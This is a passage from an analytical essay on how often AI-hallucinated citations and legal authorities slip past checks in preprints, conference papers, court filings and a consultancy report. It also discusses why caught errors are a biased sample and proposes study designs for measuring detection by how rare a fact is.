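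Later checks caught few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. The moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, but the papers they rejected had invented references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers, presumably because papers with careless references tend to have other faults. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. If the same invented references went through both kinds of screening at these rates, about two thirds would remain.

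Leading conferences have the same problem. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) studied citations that had passed peer review at these conferences. They counted only citations to works that do not exist and citations with substantially wrong author lists.

The audit can't show how many invented references authors removed before submitting. The published rate of invented references is the share of references that authors take from a model, times the share of those that are invented, times the share of invented ones that authors miss. Suppose 20% of a model's references are invented. If arXiv authors took 5% of their references from models, the published rate of 0.39% would mean that they missed 39% of the invented ones. If they took 20% of their references from models, it would mean that they missed only about 10%.

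Authors with fewer earlier papers were more likely to cite invented works, as were authors working alone or in small teams. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that newcomers know the literature less well and so have more trouble spotting invented works. But newcomers may also use language models more, which would produce the same result even if they checked citations as carefully as experienced authors do.

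Invented references also tended to carry well-known names. When the listed names matched real people, those people had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Models may attach famous names to the papers they invent. Or they may invent references with all sorts of names, and writers may remove the ones that look strange. The second explanation would mean that people check unfamiliar answers more than familiar ones, contrary to what the first view assumes. The audit can't distinguish the two explanations, because it covers only the references that remained.

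Checking may also become harder as invented citations spread. Google Scholar now lists some papers that do not exist, because published papers cite them, so a quick search can seem to confirm that they are real. Law has a similar problem, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent invented authorities.

### Court filings and a consultancy's report

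Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the court database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The total was 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise, because a case enters the database only after a court has ruled and Charlotin has found the ruling. But the database is also growing more slowly. Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The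 total grew by five a day between mid-May and 10 October, when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, recorded it as 2,184, and by 3.4 a day after that. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 entries for the United States involving such people and 587 involving lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison, attributes the pattern to the cost of legal help, which leaves people dependent on free or cheap AI tools. Her explanation fits the argument about need, but these figures can't show that lawyers check more carefully, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

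Hale (2026) reported in June, in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, that a publication by the consultancy KPMG also contained many hallucinations. Unlike a court filing, a consultancy's report has no opposing side with a reason to check its sources, so similar errors may go unnoticed for longer.

### Why the known errors are a biased sample

The court database counts errors that somebody caught. A rise in its total could mean that lawyers and litigants are making more errors or that judges are better at finding them, and a fall could mean that errors are rarer or harder to see. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that hurt the client without drawing attention. A court has little reason to record a weak argument as a hallucination, and the client may never learn that a better one existed.

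The audit avoids part of this problem because it examined every reference in its samples, whether or not anyone had complained. But it covers only citation errors, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe as among the easiest hallucinations to detect. They argue that the same errors are probably more common in policy reports and clinical notes, which is plausible, though the audit did not measure it.

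When some kinds of error are easier to check than others, the errors readers catch can seriously misrepresent the overall mix. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 invented references and 400 wrong figures, and readers catch half of the references and 2% of the figures. They would find 50 invented references and eight wrong figures. Invented references would then seem about six times as common as wrong figures, when they are a quarter as common.

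The familiar examples of hallucination come from fields with unusually good catalogues. A little-cited paper is rare in training text but easy to look up by title, while a figure from a single survey report may be equally rare and much harder to verify. Rare facts are often hard to check, but the evidence from courts and journals concerns rare facts that are easy to check.

### Whether professionals check more when the stakes are high

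The opposing view is that people check more carefully when an error would do them more harm. Getting a film's director wrong in a casual chat does little damage, so a user could reasonably skip checking it, while a surgeon or a lawyer has strong reasons to be careful. If people do check this way, they would catch a larger share of the errors that matter most, and undetected errors would do less harm than the first view suggests.

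Experiments between 2023 and 2025 found that models invented 20% to 91% of the references they generated, but no more than 2% of references in any of the four collections were invented. Much of that difference arises because authors choose most references themselves, but some of it probably reflects checking. Journals in the top tenth for impact had markedly fewer invented references than those in the bottom tenth. If care increased steadily with a journal's standing, one would also expect a steady decline across the journals in between, but there was no consistent trend.

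Charlotin, who has looked at more of the court cases than almost anyone, does not consider hallucinations a major problem and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The database contains 2,334 filings, far fewer than courts handle, which is reassuring if most lawyers who use AI check its citations.

Lawyers face fines and suspension, yet many still failed to check something that takes minutes to look up. Vaquill counted 207 US entries involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. High stakes evidently don't guarantee that people will check when they are short of time or already trust the tool. High stakes also prompt checking only when people know about them. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together may not realise that the answer depends on a rare interaction, and so has no reason to treat the question as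 unusual.

### How to measure detection by rarity

Researchers could test the second premise directly by sorting facts into common and rare, based on how often they appear in an open collection of training text. They could then give people answers to questions about both kinds of fact, with a random half of the answers made false. The false answers would have to be equally plausible for common and rare facts. Otherwise, people might catch more errors about common facts only because those errors were more absurd.

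Participants would be free to search, but searching would take time away from other paid tasks, as it does in ordinary work. The researchers would record whether each person looked the answer up and whether they then rejected it. They would also need judgments of true answers to measure false alarms, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error. To distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 40% rate with 80% power, the study would need about 385 false answers in each group, and more if each person judged several.

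Such a study could settle several disputes if it had specialists and newcomers judge the same facts, with and without links to sources, and with plain or hedged wording. A link might prompt people to check, or it might reassure them so much that they never open it. Not opening it would be most harmful when the source is real but doesn't support the claim, as is often the case with models that use search.

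A laboratory test would still leave out the questions people choose for themselves. To estimate the number of errors in real documents, including those that checkers miss, two people could independently check the same claims. If one found 30 errors, the other found 20, and 12 were the same, the estimated total would be 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. Together they would have found 38, leaving about 12 that both missed. This method underestimates the total when some errors are hard for everyone to find, so researchers would have to apply it separately to common and rare facts. Even then, they would have to treat the estimate for rare facts as a minimum.
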